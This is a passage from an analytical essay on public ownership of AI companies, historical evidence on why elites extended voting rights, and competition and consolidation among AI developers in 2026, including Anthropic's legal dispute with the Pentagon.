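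His administration already owns parts of many other companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Cato analyst Tad DeHaven says the administration acted without approval from Congress. The largest investment is about 10% of the chip maker Intel. The government owns these stakes, and citizens receive no individual payments from them.

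The U.S. government's deals with Intel and U.S. Steel also show that a government can separate profits from control as easily as a founder can. At Intel, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. At U.S. Steel, it took a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions without owning a large part of the company.

### Who votes, and who can stop the payment

Alaska and Norway have turned oil money into large public funds, but citizens do not vote the shares in either fund. A state corporation manages the Alaska Permanent Fund, and the governor appoints its six trustees. Norway's central bank manages the Norwegian fund for the Ministry of Finance. The bank votes at thousands of company meetings and usually publishes its choices five days in advance. Norwegians can influence the fund only by electing the parliament that sets its rules.

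Alaska pays each eligible resident a yearly dividend from its Permanent Fund. According to the findings in S. 4825, the dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The state constitution protects the money in the fund, but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the payment roughly in half because falling oil prices had left the state short of revenue. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the cut in 2017, ruling that the legislature must approve the money each year and that the governor can veto it.

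Alaskans could still vote on the matter, and in 2018 they elected as governor Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore larger dividends. But in most years legislators kept paying less than the traditional formula would have given. A government that needs money for something else can cut even a popular payment that goes to nearly everyone.

The Norwegian government may spend about 3% of the value of its sovereign wealth fund each year, and the money goes into the general budget alongside taxes. Citizens receive no individual payment that they could lose. They benefit through hospitals and schools, on terms that parliament can change.

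S. 4825 would leave citizens in much the same position as Alaskans. The bill authorises Congress to distribute 5% of the fund's average value each year but doesn't require it to, and Congress could spend the money on services instead. By the standard set at the start, the payment is closer to a favour than a lasting right. Individual accounts would be safer, because taking back shares that people already own would be harder than reducing next year's payment. But each owner would have very few votes, and someone in financial trouble might withdraw the money early, leaving the shares to people who could afford to wait.

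### The government as owner and referee

Public ownership could also end the separation between government and AI companies that protects citizens. A government that doesn't depend on AI profits can fine a developer or delay a dangerous model without losing income. Once it owns shares, it loses money each time. DeHaven told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee, and that a referee with "a personal stake in the teams" creates many problems. The government might favour companies it owns over their competitors. This could lead the state to absorb AI companies even if nobody intended it.

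How serious this is depends on the size of the stake, because the government already shares in profits through taxes. If a company makes $100 before tax, the federal government takes $21 in corporate income tax. A 5% stake would entitle it to about $4 of the remaining $79, raising its total to about $25. A 50% stake would raise the total to more than $60. So a small stake without votes would change the government's incentives only a little, but owning half of every company could change them a great deal.

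An owner with equal stakes in every developer would have no reason to favour one of them, but would have a reason to restrain competition among them. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that the commission's representatives would sit on the boards of competing companies, share the same goals and probably vote alike. For this reason, American law generally forbids one person to be a director of two competitors. S. 4825 would ban the commission from coordinating the companies' competitive conduct, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when every representative has the same instructions.

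If the ban did work, it might prevent useful coordination. Suppose five developers are racing to release a dangerous model, and the commission wants all five to wait six months. Voting for the delay at only one company would leave that company behind, and voting for it at all five could count as illegal coordination. A regulator could order the delay openly without owning any shares.

Citizens who owned half of each company would have little reason to want high prices at home. If each paid $100 more for AI and the extra profit came back equally through the fund, they would recover at most $50. But if foreign customers paid the extra $100, American citizens would gain. Public ownership in one country could therefore give its voters a reason to support its companies' power over people in other countries.

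Norway has limited several of these dangers by having its sovereign wealth fund invest almost entirely abroad and generally own no more than 10% of any company's voting shares. Its government doesn't regulate most of the companies the fund invests in, and has little control over them. In November 2025 the fund voted against Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, worth up to about $1 trillion, but the other shareholders easily approved it. The United States could copy the 10% limit, but it couldn't avoid owning shares in companies it regulates, because so many leading AI developers are American.

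The government could still choose where the fund's income goes. If the fund paid the Treasury, the government would depend less on taxpayers, as governments with oil revenue do. If the fund paid citizens directly, the government would have to tax them to get the money back, so they would keep some of the leverage taxpayers have, provided the government couldn't stop the payments.

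## Whether past reforms came from elite splits or popular pressure

Earlier reforms could have come from factions looking for votes, or from elites that feared the public or needed its labour. Knowing which mattered more would help predict whether rival AI holders would do anything for people who can neither strike nor revolt. The two explanations are hard to separate because most reforms came when elites were divided and the public was restless at the same time. Researchers therefore look for places or periods where one of these conditions varied more than the other.

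### Riots and the Reform Act of 1832

Britain's first Reform Act moved parliamentary seats from nearly empty boroughs to industrial cities and roughly doubled the electorate, from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. The Whigs, forerunners of the Liberals, supported it and the Tories opposed it. The 1831 general election was in effect a referendum on the bill.

Between that election and the one in 1830, farm labourers across much of southern and eastern England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money in the "Swing riots". Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted those within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. The labourers could not vote and do not seem to have been campaigning for parliamentary reform, so it is less likely that they rioted mainly where reform was already popular.

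The Whigs and their Radical allies won on average 42.9% of a constituency's seats in 1830 and 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck estimate that each nearby riot added 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for a constituency's earlier results, its economy and the influence of local patrons. The average constituency had about 9.5 riots nearby, which would account for about 4.5 points, or a third of the increase, although Aidt and Franck put the share at about half. They also compared constituencies that had more than one riot with similar ones that had one or none, and found a difference of about 14 points.

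Their third method relies on the riots having begun near Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the roads. Travel time from Sevenoaks helps predict how many riots a constituency had, and the method assumes it has no other connection with how the constituency's politics changed that winter. The estimated effect is about 2.5 points per riot. At 9.5 riots that is 24 points, more than the whole increase, which implies that the Whigs would have lost ground without the riots. An effect that large calls for caution, because places far from Sevenoaks differed from nearby ones in many ways. But the riots do not predict the results in 1826 or 1830, which came before most of the riots, so a lasting difference between regions is unlikely to explain the finding.

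The riots therefore probably won votes for reform, but reform was an election issue because the elite was divided. Whig leaders had wanted a limited reform for years, partly because they expected the new propertied voters to support them. They had tried in the 1820s and failed. They took office in November 1830, the month the riots peaked, because the Tories could not agree on a prime minister. Because the two events coincided, it is hard to know whether the riots or the elite split would have been enough alone.

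The Act left the labourers themselves without the vote, and the Whig government suppressed their riots with troops. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters may have hoped a limited reform would keep radical leaders from joining forces with the poor. So a faction can respond to a threat from one group by giving rights to another.

### A majority of one

The bill had passed its first major vote in the Commons on 22 March 1831, by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, compared violence, peaceful campaigning and self-interest as possible influences on how the 466 English members present had voted. They allowed for party, since most members voted with their own side. The exceptions were 37 Tories who supported the bill and eight Whigs who opposed it.

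Members whose counties had 58,000 more people taking part in protests of any kind were about 9 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Petitions and peaceful campaigning mattered more than violence. Aidt and Franck found that violence in towns had some influence, but they could detect none from violence in the countryside. Self-interest also mattered. The bill gave counties more seats and gave the vote to tenants whom landlords could influence, and members for county seats were 27 points more likely to vote in favour. But members whose own boroughs would disappear were no more likely than others to oppose it.

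Aidt and Franck conclude that these influences were strong enough to change the two votes that would have defeated the bill. But the bill passed by only one vote, so even a weak influence could have been decisive.

Comparing areas also misses any fear that members everywhere shared. A revolution had overthrown the French king in July 1830, and in November Earl Grey, the Whig prime minister, told the Lords he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Aidt and Franck cite a study by Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt, who found that the interest rate investors demanded on British government bonds rose before the Act passed and fell immediately afterwards. This suggests that the Act resolved something investors feared, though it could have been the political deadlock as much as a revolution.

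Public pressure may have mattered most at the end. After the House of Lords rejected the bill, the king and Grey could not agree on how to pass it, and Grey resigned in May 1832. Unrest followed in the industrial towns. The king then gave up on forming a Tory government and promised to appoint new lords if necessary. The Tory lords gave way. Neither of Aidt and Franck's tests covers these weeks.

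*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh, 2021) argues instead that the Whigs passed the Act to limit what ministers could do, so that Parliament could safely give the state more power to repress. The Whigs first strengthened Parliament's control over public money, then reformed elections, and soon afterwards invested heavily in professional police. This sequence fits the argument but doesn't prove that the Whigs planned it. If the argument is right, elites may extend the vote and build up their means of repression together, rather than choosing between them.

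### Who called the crowds in 1867

Party competition and protest are harder to separate in 1867. Aidt and Franck point out that by the 1860s organised groups were leading the protests to influence the government. The Reform League, which campaigned for working men's votes, had called the Hyde Park meeting of July 1866. In 1884, before the next Reform Act, Radical and Liberal leaders organised protests to push their Whig allies further, so protest can be part of a struggle within the elite.

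The timing in 1867 fits both explanations. On 6 May the Reform League met in Hyde Park again despite a government ban, and the government did not stop it. Eleven days later Disraeli accepted Hodgkinson's amendment on tenants' local taxes. He may have felt pressure from the crowds, but he also needed the votes of Liberal backbenchers, and accepting an amendment from one of them could keep their leader, Gladstone, from taking control of the bill. We can't tell how much each motive mattered from a single reform, with no comparison between places that did and didn't have protests.

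### Public money after reform

Some economists try to infer elites' motives for reform from how governments taxed and spent afterwards. If elites gave poor people the vote to avoid a revolution, one would expect higher taxes and more money for the poor. If elites wanted public goods instead of favours, one would expect more spending on things like sewers.

Aidt and Jensen (2013), in *Democratization and the Size of Government*, studied nine Western European countries between 1820 and 1913. Government spending per person rose as more people gained the vote, but revenue per person grew with the electorate only after about 40% of men could vote. They warn that the pattern in revenue may not be causal and that countries differed widely.

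In *Political Rights, Property Rights, and Economic Development*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski uses an example to show why the first extensions of the vote might even reduce taxes. He imagines seven people with incomes of 10, 7, 5, 3, 3, 0 and 0. Those with the vote tax everyone at the same rate and divide the money equally among themselves, though some of it is lost in the process. The voter with the middle income chooses the rate.

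| Who can vote | Income of the middle voter | Tax rate chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The richest three | 7 | 50% |
| The richest five | 5 | 21% |
| All seven | 3 | 50% |

When only three people vote, they tax the others for their own benefit. When five vote, they can take little from the people who still can't vote, and they share it among more voters. When everyone votes, the middle voter is poor enough to gain from taxing the rich. So a wider franchise can help the poor at first by reducing how much governments take from them.

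Przeworski also quotes Lizzeri and Persico's observation that reform in England was not followed by a large transfer of money from the elite to people who had lacked the vote. This counts against the idea that the early reforms gave the poor control of the budget. It is weaker evidence about why elites passed the reforms, because an elite might enfranchise the middle class either because it feared revolution and wanted to deprive the poor of leaders, or because it wanted clean water.

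### Italy's sudden extension of the vote

Italy enlarged its electorate in 1912 from just under 3 million men to 8.65 million. The prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, had proposed the reform in June 1911. It gave the vote to all men over 30 and to younger men who had served in the army, while others in their twenties still had to meet the old requirements.

The Socialists, who might have been expected to demand this reform, showed little enthusiasm for it. Larcinese recounts in *Enfranchisement and Representation* that their leader Filippo Turati called the law a benefit that others had imposed, not one his party had won. Many industrial workers in northern cities could already vote, and Socialist leaders there were unsure how peasants would vote. This is therefore one of the clearer cases of a leader extending the franchise without an organised workers' party forcing him to.

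Italy kept the same 508 electoral districts, which allowed Larcinese to compare the elections of 1909 and 1913. The number of voters rose from 2,145 to 16,704 in Regalbuto, Sicily, but only from 8,493 to 10,702 in one district of Milan. Where more people gained the vote, parties that wanted social reform increased their vote share but did not win more seats, and aristocrats and other traditional elites did not lose seats.

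Larcinese attributes this partly to violence and intimidation in closely contested districts, and partly to a secret agreement between conservative candidates and a Catholic electoral organisation. The candidates promised to support Catholic education and oppose divorce. In return, the Church suspended its ban on voting in more than two thirds of the districts. The reformers gained votes mostly in districts where the extra votes did not change who won, and lost in the close ones.

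Larcinese's comparison is good evidence of the effects of the new votes, but it cannot show Giolitti's reasons for the reform. Larcinese argues that the efforts to blunt the reform make sense if it came from a conflict within the elite, because the losing side still had money and influence to use against it. At least in the short run, those efforts are harder to reconcile with Acemoglu and Robinson's view that elites extend the vote as a binding promise. Later events limit how far this argument can be taken. In 1919, after a world war and a change to proportional representation, the Socialists won more seats than any other party. By the mid-1920s Mussolini had established a dictatorship.

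In the decades before 1912, competition within Italy's elite also did little to open politics. Governing politicians formed shifting factions around personal networks and won elections through patronage and fraud, so they had little need for new voters.

### Comparing many countries

In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), Przeworski uses data on suffrage from around the world since representative institutions began, and concludes that poorer men mostly won the vote by threatening revolution. But his statistics leave out the United States, where states set different rules, and he does not study cases in which governments took the vote away.

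Unrest at home is a flawed measure of the threat of revolution, because people may protest when they already expect reform. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen instead used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to explain reforms in Europe between 1820 and 1938. They found strong support for the view that the threat of revolution caused reform. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report similar evidence from Africa in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. A revolution in a neighbouring country is less likely to result from a country's own politics, but besides frightening the elite, it may give reformers new ideas or divide a government over how to respond.

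Roger Congleton objects that governments in essentially all the countries he studied passed their liberal reforms under existing constitutional rules, as quoted in Democratic Audit's copy of the article. This shows that rulers kept enough control to follow their own procedures, but they may still have been afraid, since Britain passed the 1832 Act by the normal procedure during serious unrest.

Evidence that rulers gave men the vote because they needed soldiers is mixed. Aidt and Jensen found some signs that war led to suffrage reform. Przeworski found that the size of a country's armed forces made no difference. *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, by Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, found a complicated connection between conscription and democratisation.

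More recent transitions often lacked a struggle between rich and poor. *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), by Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, examined countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over distribution between elites and the masses in just over half of the cases. The rest did not necessarily result from elite splits, because foreign pressure could also push a government towards democracy, and people sometimes protested about things other than inequality. The count depends on how researchers judge each case.

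Ansell and Samuels tested their theory about newly rich groups by comparing inequality and democratisation across countries and over time. Countries with more unequal incomes were more likely to become democratic, while those with more unequal land ownership were less likely to. This fits the idea that rising manufacturers and merchants pressed landowners to share power, and it counts against theories in which inequality mainly makes the rich afraid of the poor. But historical figures on inequality are rough, and they do not show who demanded reform.

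Daniel Treisman's *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) reviews democratisations since 1800 and concludes that deliberate choice could explain at most about a third of them. In the rest, rulers tried to keep power and blundered. Some called elections they expected to win, some began wars they lost, and others allowed limited reforms they could not contain. The exact proportion is uncertain because identifying a mistake requires judging what the ruler intended. If Treisman is broadly right, neither a wish for allies nor a sensible response to unrest explains most transitions. AI that helped rulers predict elections and detect opposition could then remove one of the main ways people have gained political rights.

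### Votes for women

Women's suffrage is the best historical test of whether a group can gain the vote when elites have little reason to fear armed revolt from it. Przeworski finds that parties treated women's suffrage mainly as a way to win elections.

Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, divides the countries that enfranchised women into four groups. In 15% of countries, women gained the vote as part of a reform for all citizens. In 28%, a conqueror or colonial power imposed it. In 44%, women gained it gradually, after some men already had it, and the remaining 14% followed mixed paths, often when a country returned to democracy. She argues that in the gradual cases, politicians supported reform when they faced competition and believed women would on average vote for their party.

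The same reasoning explains why some politicians refused. The French Chamber of Deputies voted for women's suffrage in 1919, but the Senate blocked it throughout the interwar years. Many of the Senate's powerful Radicals feared that women would vote as the Catholic Church advised. French women did not vote in a national election until 1945.

DuBois writes in *Woman Suffrage and the Left* that in the overwhelming majority of cases, women gained the vote after a women's movement had demanded it. Such a movement could change a party's calculations by offering practical help before women could offer votes. In 1912 Britain's largest suffragist organisation began raising money and campaigning for Labour candidates, after the Labour Party had promised to oppose any extension of the vote that left women out. More militant British campaigners smashed windows and set fire to buildings, causing real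 disorder but nothing close to an armed revolution.

Rich men also gave up relatively little by granting women's suffrage. Women belonged to every class, so enfranchising them shifted the balance between rich and poor much less than enfranchising male workers had. Przeworski notes that Acemoglu and Robinson excluded women's suffrage from their theory for this reason. People who all depended on payments from AI holders might want much more from a faction than the rich gave up by granting women's suffrage.

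The electoral route also required elections that politicians could lose. According to Przeworski, some of the parties that competed for women's votes had earlier organised poorer men, after those men gained the vote. If poorer men gained the vote by threatening revolution, women's suffrage depended partly on that earlier popular pressure, even where women themselves posed no threat.

### When rivals take the vote away

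Competing elites can also shrink the electorate, as French conservatives did in 1850. The most important American example is the disenfranchisement of Black men in the South, who had gained the vote after the Civil War. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. White Democrats used violence and fraud to limit Black voting, but many Black men kept voting for years, and rival factions sometimes sought their support.

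In North Carolina, white farmers in the new Populist Party allied with the Republicans, whose supporters included most Black voters. The alliance won the legislature in 1894 and made it easier to vote. A divided elite is supposed to produce this kind of alliance. The Democrats regained the legislature in 1898 after a campaign of racist propaganda and intimidation. Two days after the election, armed white supremacists overthrew the city government of Wilmington and killed many Black residents. In 1900 the state adopted a literacy test designed to exclude Black voters while exempting most white ones.

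Other Southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and similar rules, which also excluded many poor white men. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The federal government had the power to intervene but mostly stopped trying. In 1891 the Senate abandoned a bill for federal supervision of elections, and in 1898 the Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's voting rules. Most Black Southerners could not vote freely until after the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

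Southern landowners depended heavily on Black workers throughout this period, but this did not protect the workers' votes, because landowners and officials could use debt, criminal law and violence to keep them working. So people can lose political rights even when elites need them, if a faction can get what it needs by force. Black men's votes had been valuable to one side, which gave the other side a reason to exclude them. Whether a faction seeks voters' support or disenfranchises them depends on who controls the police, courts and armed men, and on whether anyone outside the contest will defend the voters' rights.

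### A past in which elites always needed people

Elite splits have sometimes widened political rights with little popular pressure. The best examples are Italy's reform of 1912 and many of the gradual extensions to women. In both, politicians already had to win elections, and organised groups still affected how much influence the new votes carried. There is weaker evidence that elites gave poorer men the vote without any fear of unrest. The Whigs' failures before 1830 suggest that a faction's wish for reform was often not enough.

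No elite in these cases could run its economy and army almost without people. The unarmed women of 1912 did much of the world's paid and unpaid work, and Giolitti's Italy needed peasants as farmers and soldiers. Statistical studies can compare countries that needed somewhat more or fewer soldiers, but they cannot show what happens when a country needs almost none.

Suppose a split within the elite has so far raised the chance of reform by 20 percentage points. That effect may be the same however much elites need ordinary people, or it may shrink proportionally as they need them less.

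| How much of their work and force elites need people for | Effect of a split if need doesn't matter | Effect of a split if need does matter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points | 20 points |
| 90% | 20 points | 18 points |
| 10% | 20 points | 2 points |

If every past case lies between 90% and 100%, the two explanations' predictions differ by at most 2 points, which is too little to detect even with a few hundred reforms. At 10%, they differ by 18 points. More past cases in the same range would make the 20-point estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

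Most of this research is also about why people gained the vote, while citizens of democracies would mainly need to keep theirs and make sure it still affected political decisions. For them, France in 1850 and the American South, where many people lost the vote, may be closer precedents than Britain in 1832. Przeworski's worldwide statistics leave out the French and Southern cases.

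## Whether AI developers, investors and states are still rivals

By late 2026 the holders of advanced AI were competing hard in some ways and becoming more closely tied in others. The table shows what consolidation would look like on several measures.

| Measure | Sign of consolidation |
|---|---|
| Best model | One developer stays ahead for years and its lead grows |
| Open-weight models | They fall further behind, or companies stop releasing them |
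| Customers | One developer keeps gaining customers and its rivals can't win them back |
| Chips and cloud services | Developers can buy from only one supplier, which may also compete with them |
| Ownership | The same investors hold similar stakes in every developer and can influence them |
| Releases | Developers decide together what to release and when |
| Governments | Officials can direct every developer, or rival states control AI jointly |

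### The lead in capability

GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026. Half of them led for no more than about seven weeks.

A new record-setting model often came from the company that already held the lead. In Epoch AI's list of such models, the lead passed from one company to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But OpenAI held the lead for about 80% of that time, and each of Google's two leads lasted less than a month. Some of the changes are uncertain because the models' scores were so close. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 in one edition of Epoch's index and narrowly missed it in another.

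The contest became closer in the autumn. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Argon was Google's first large new model in more than seven months. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave it 53 points on a different index, level with Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model.

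Four weeks later Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked first with 59 points on a revised version of that index. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) put it one point ahead of Anthropic's best model, two ahead of OpenAI's and nine ahead of Meta's.

So far, Google's return is evidence that whoever leads won't necessarily keep pulling away. It is weaker evidence that a small company could catch up too, because Google has its own chips and data centres and a very profitable search business.

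Different companies also lead at different tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 still led in programming. On a test of office work, Gemini 4 Carbon trailed models from Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot.

These rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. Google has so far offered Carbon only to selected users, and any developer may be keeping a better model for its own researchers. A company could therefore be far ahead of its rivals even if the rankings place them close together.

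### Open-weight models and the price of imitation

If open-weight models stay close behind the best closed ones, customers always have an alternative. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026, roughly the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its *Open-weight models* lists an estimate of about three months from October 2025. The gap may have grown a little, but two rough averages aren't enough to establish a trend. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026.

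Being a few months behind matters less if a model is good enough to sell. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in 2025. They think newer open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Open models also compete on price. Carbon costs about 13 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Tom's Hardware, though DeepSeek's model scores 32 to Carbon's 59.

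The strongest open models come mostly from Chinese companies, so American customers could lose this alternative if their government restricted Chinese models. Officials have security reasons to consider this. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack. A restriction would remove some dangerous models from the American market, but it would also reduce the competitive pressure on American developers.

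### Customers

Sales have moved between developers as well. Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that OpenAI's share of business spending on models had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 27%, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. An investor's estimates deserve some caution, and these are now a year old.

The three companies together contributed about 0.27 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration in 2023 and 0.28 in 2025. Their contribution barely changed even though the leader lost almost half of its share and a competitor overtook it. That turnover is good evidence of rivalry, but the three companies' combined share also rose from 69% to 88%, leaving only 12% for everyone else.

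Google's 50% launch discount on Argon and Carbon suggests that developers still compete on price. A discount can also be an attempt to drive out competitors that can't afford to match it, and a price rise after they leave would suggest that it was.

### Chips, cloud services and data centres

Fewer companies compete to supply the developers with computing power. The Congressional Research Service estimates that large American technology companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. In the third quarter of that year, Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share of the world market for cloud services at 29%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. These shares include ordinary business computing, so they are only a rough guide to who controls the computing power for AI.

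Developers have become less dependent on any one of these companies. OpenAI no longer has to rely on Microsoft alone and signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. If one supplier raised its prices or withheld capacity, either developer could move some of its work elsewhere, though not quickly.

AI developers have less choice over who manufactures their chips than over who designs them. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design competing chips, but all three depend heavily on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to manufacture the most advanced ones. A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's therefore still depends on TSMC.

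### Companies that own parts of several rivals

In 2024 OpenAI sought to keep its investors separate from those of its rivals, but that separation has not lasted. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025, and the next month it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and also has stakes in OpenAI and xAI. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

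Common ownership weakens rivalry less when an investor's stakes in the rival companies are unequal. If $100 million of profit moves from Anthropic to OpenAI, an investor with 25% of OpenAI and 1% of Anthropic gains $25 million and loses $1 million, so it still has reason to favour OpenAI.

Nvidia's stakes may be more even, but it also sells chips to both companies. It would lose sales if they agreed to build data centres more slowly, even if doing so raised the developers' profits.

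Investors may also have little power to stop a developer from competing. Court documents from early 2025 showed that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights and no seat on its board. The two companies still sell competing models.

Competition authorities have examined these partnerships but have not broken them up. In a January 2025 report, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that cloud companies could gain sensitive information about developers and make it harder for those developers to switch suppliers. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it.

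In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main website where developers distribute open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia promised to leave the site open, but it could still favour models that run best on its own chips, which would hurt competing chip makers.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought Cursor, a programming tool that lets users choose between models from several developers. OpenAI responded in August by announcing that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. The two companies were acting as rivals, but the result would be less choice for Cursor's users. Hostility between developers can divide a market into camps, each with its own models and tools.

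### Proposals to slow down together

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in whatever other developers did. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, endorsed Amodei's view, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

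On a favourable reading, these companies were trying to escape a race that endangers everyone. A delay might help against attacks like those on Firefox. If developers waited a few months before releasing a model capable of them, software companies could repair their products first.

A less favourable reading is that a pause for everyone benefits the leading developer. If that developer earns an extra $100 million a month from having the best model, and expects a rival to overtake it in three months, its lead is worth another $300 million. A six-month pause would raise that to $900 million, and the rival would lose six months of the same advantage. A company could therefore propose a pause out of sincere concern for safety or a wish to stay ahead.

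The reactions only partly fit this reading. Meta was behind and its chief executive was unenthusiastic, but Musk approved even though xAI was also behind. Anthropic and OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators also doesn't limit competition, since a company can do so and still release its models as fast as it likes. Google announced both Argon and Carbon within seven weeks of Amodei's essay, so its releases showed no obvious sign of an industry agreement to slow down.

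It is unclear whether American antitrust law would allow AI developers to agree on the pace of releases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a rule against competing on price by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not defend the rule by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Developers could argue that a shared testing standard improves their products and does not restrict prices, which is a stronger defence than the engineers had. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement.

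An agreement's terms matter more than its name. Published tests that any newcomer can use would leave developers free to compete and give the public information, unlike a private schedule of who may release what and when.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The clearest conflict between a developer and a state in 2026 was over how the US military could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic wanted to prevent their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security. By March the government had designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government could then also stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

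Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge found that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly about how officials should use AI.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the restrictions Anthropic trains into its models would block work the department considered necessary.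 Trump had appointed both judges in the majority, and an earlier Republican president had appointed the dissenter.

The second ruling lets the Defense Department keep removing Anthropic's models and forbid contractors to use them in work for the department, but it doesn't ban them from the whole federal government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could now use a law associated with hostile suppliers against any American supplier whose restrictions they dislike.

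Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government asked the court to refuse on 18 November (*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

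This is a real split among elites, and one side is defending a limit on surveillance that would benefit people outside the dispute. In *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a free-market campaign group, McGarry (2026) argues that even a company pursuing its own profit can be a counterweight to the state. He thinks the government should simply have ended the contract and found another supplier.

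If the government can easily find another supplier, one company's refusal protects nobody from surveillance. Within hours of its break with Anthropic in February, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department, which Altman said included similar limits. If five developers each had an independent 80% chance of refusing a request, all five would refuse only about a third of the time. Competition makes it more likely that someone will expose an abuse, but also that someone will agree to take part in one. Developers could resist more effectively by refusing together, but that kind of coordination worries competition authorities.

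A company's refusal also does not give citizens a lasting right, because Anthropic could change its policy or lose its appeal. Congress, however, could turn the same limit into a law that binds every supplier and the government. So far Anthropic's most visible allies have been former officials, scholars and other companies, including Microsoft, which supported it in the California case. Anthropic has won a partial victory in the courts without a mass movement, so the dispute is weak evidence that elite factions will turn to the public for support.

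### The White House accord and the FTC inquiry

Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, the company joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing an accord with Trump. The companies agreed to keep internal safety controls, appoint outside auditors and have a board committee oversee them. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The next day an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

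Within a week, the same government had defeated Anthropic in court, reached an agreement with it and confirmed an investigation of it. Under state absorption, by contrast, officials would choose what the companies built, and companies that objected would have no independent court to go to. But the accord does bring competitors into a single arrangement with the president, and it did not need the consent of Congress. If it replaced legislation, AI holders would have settled among themselves a question that voters might have influenced.

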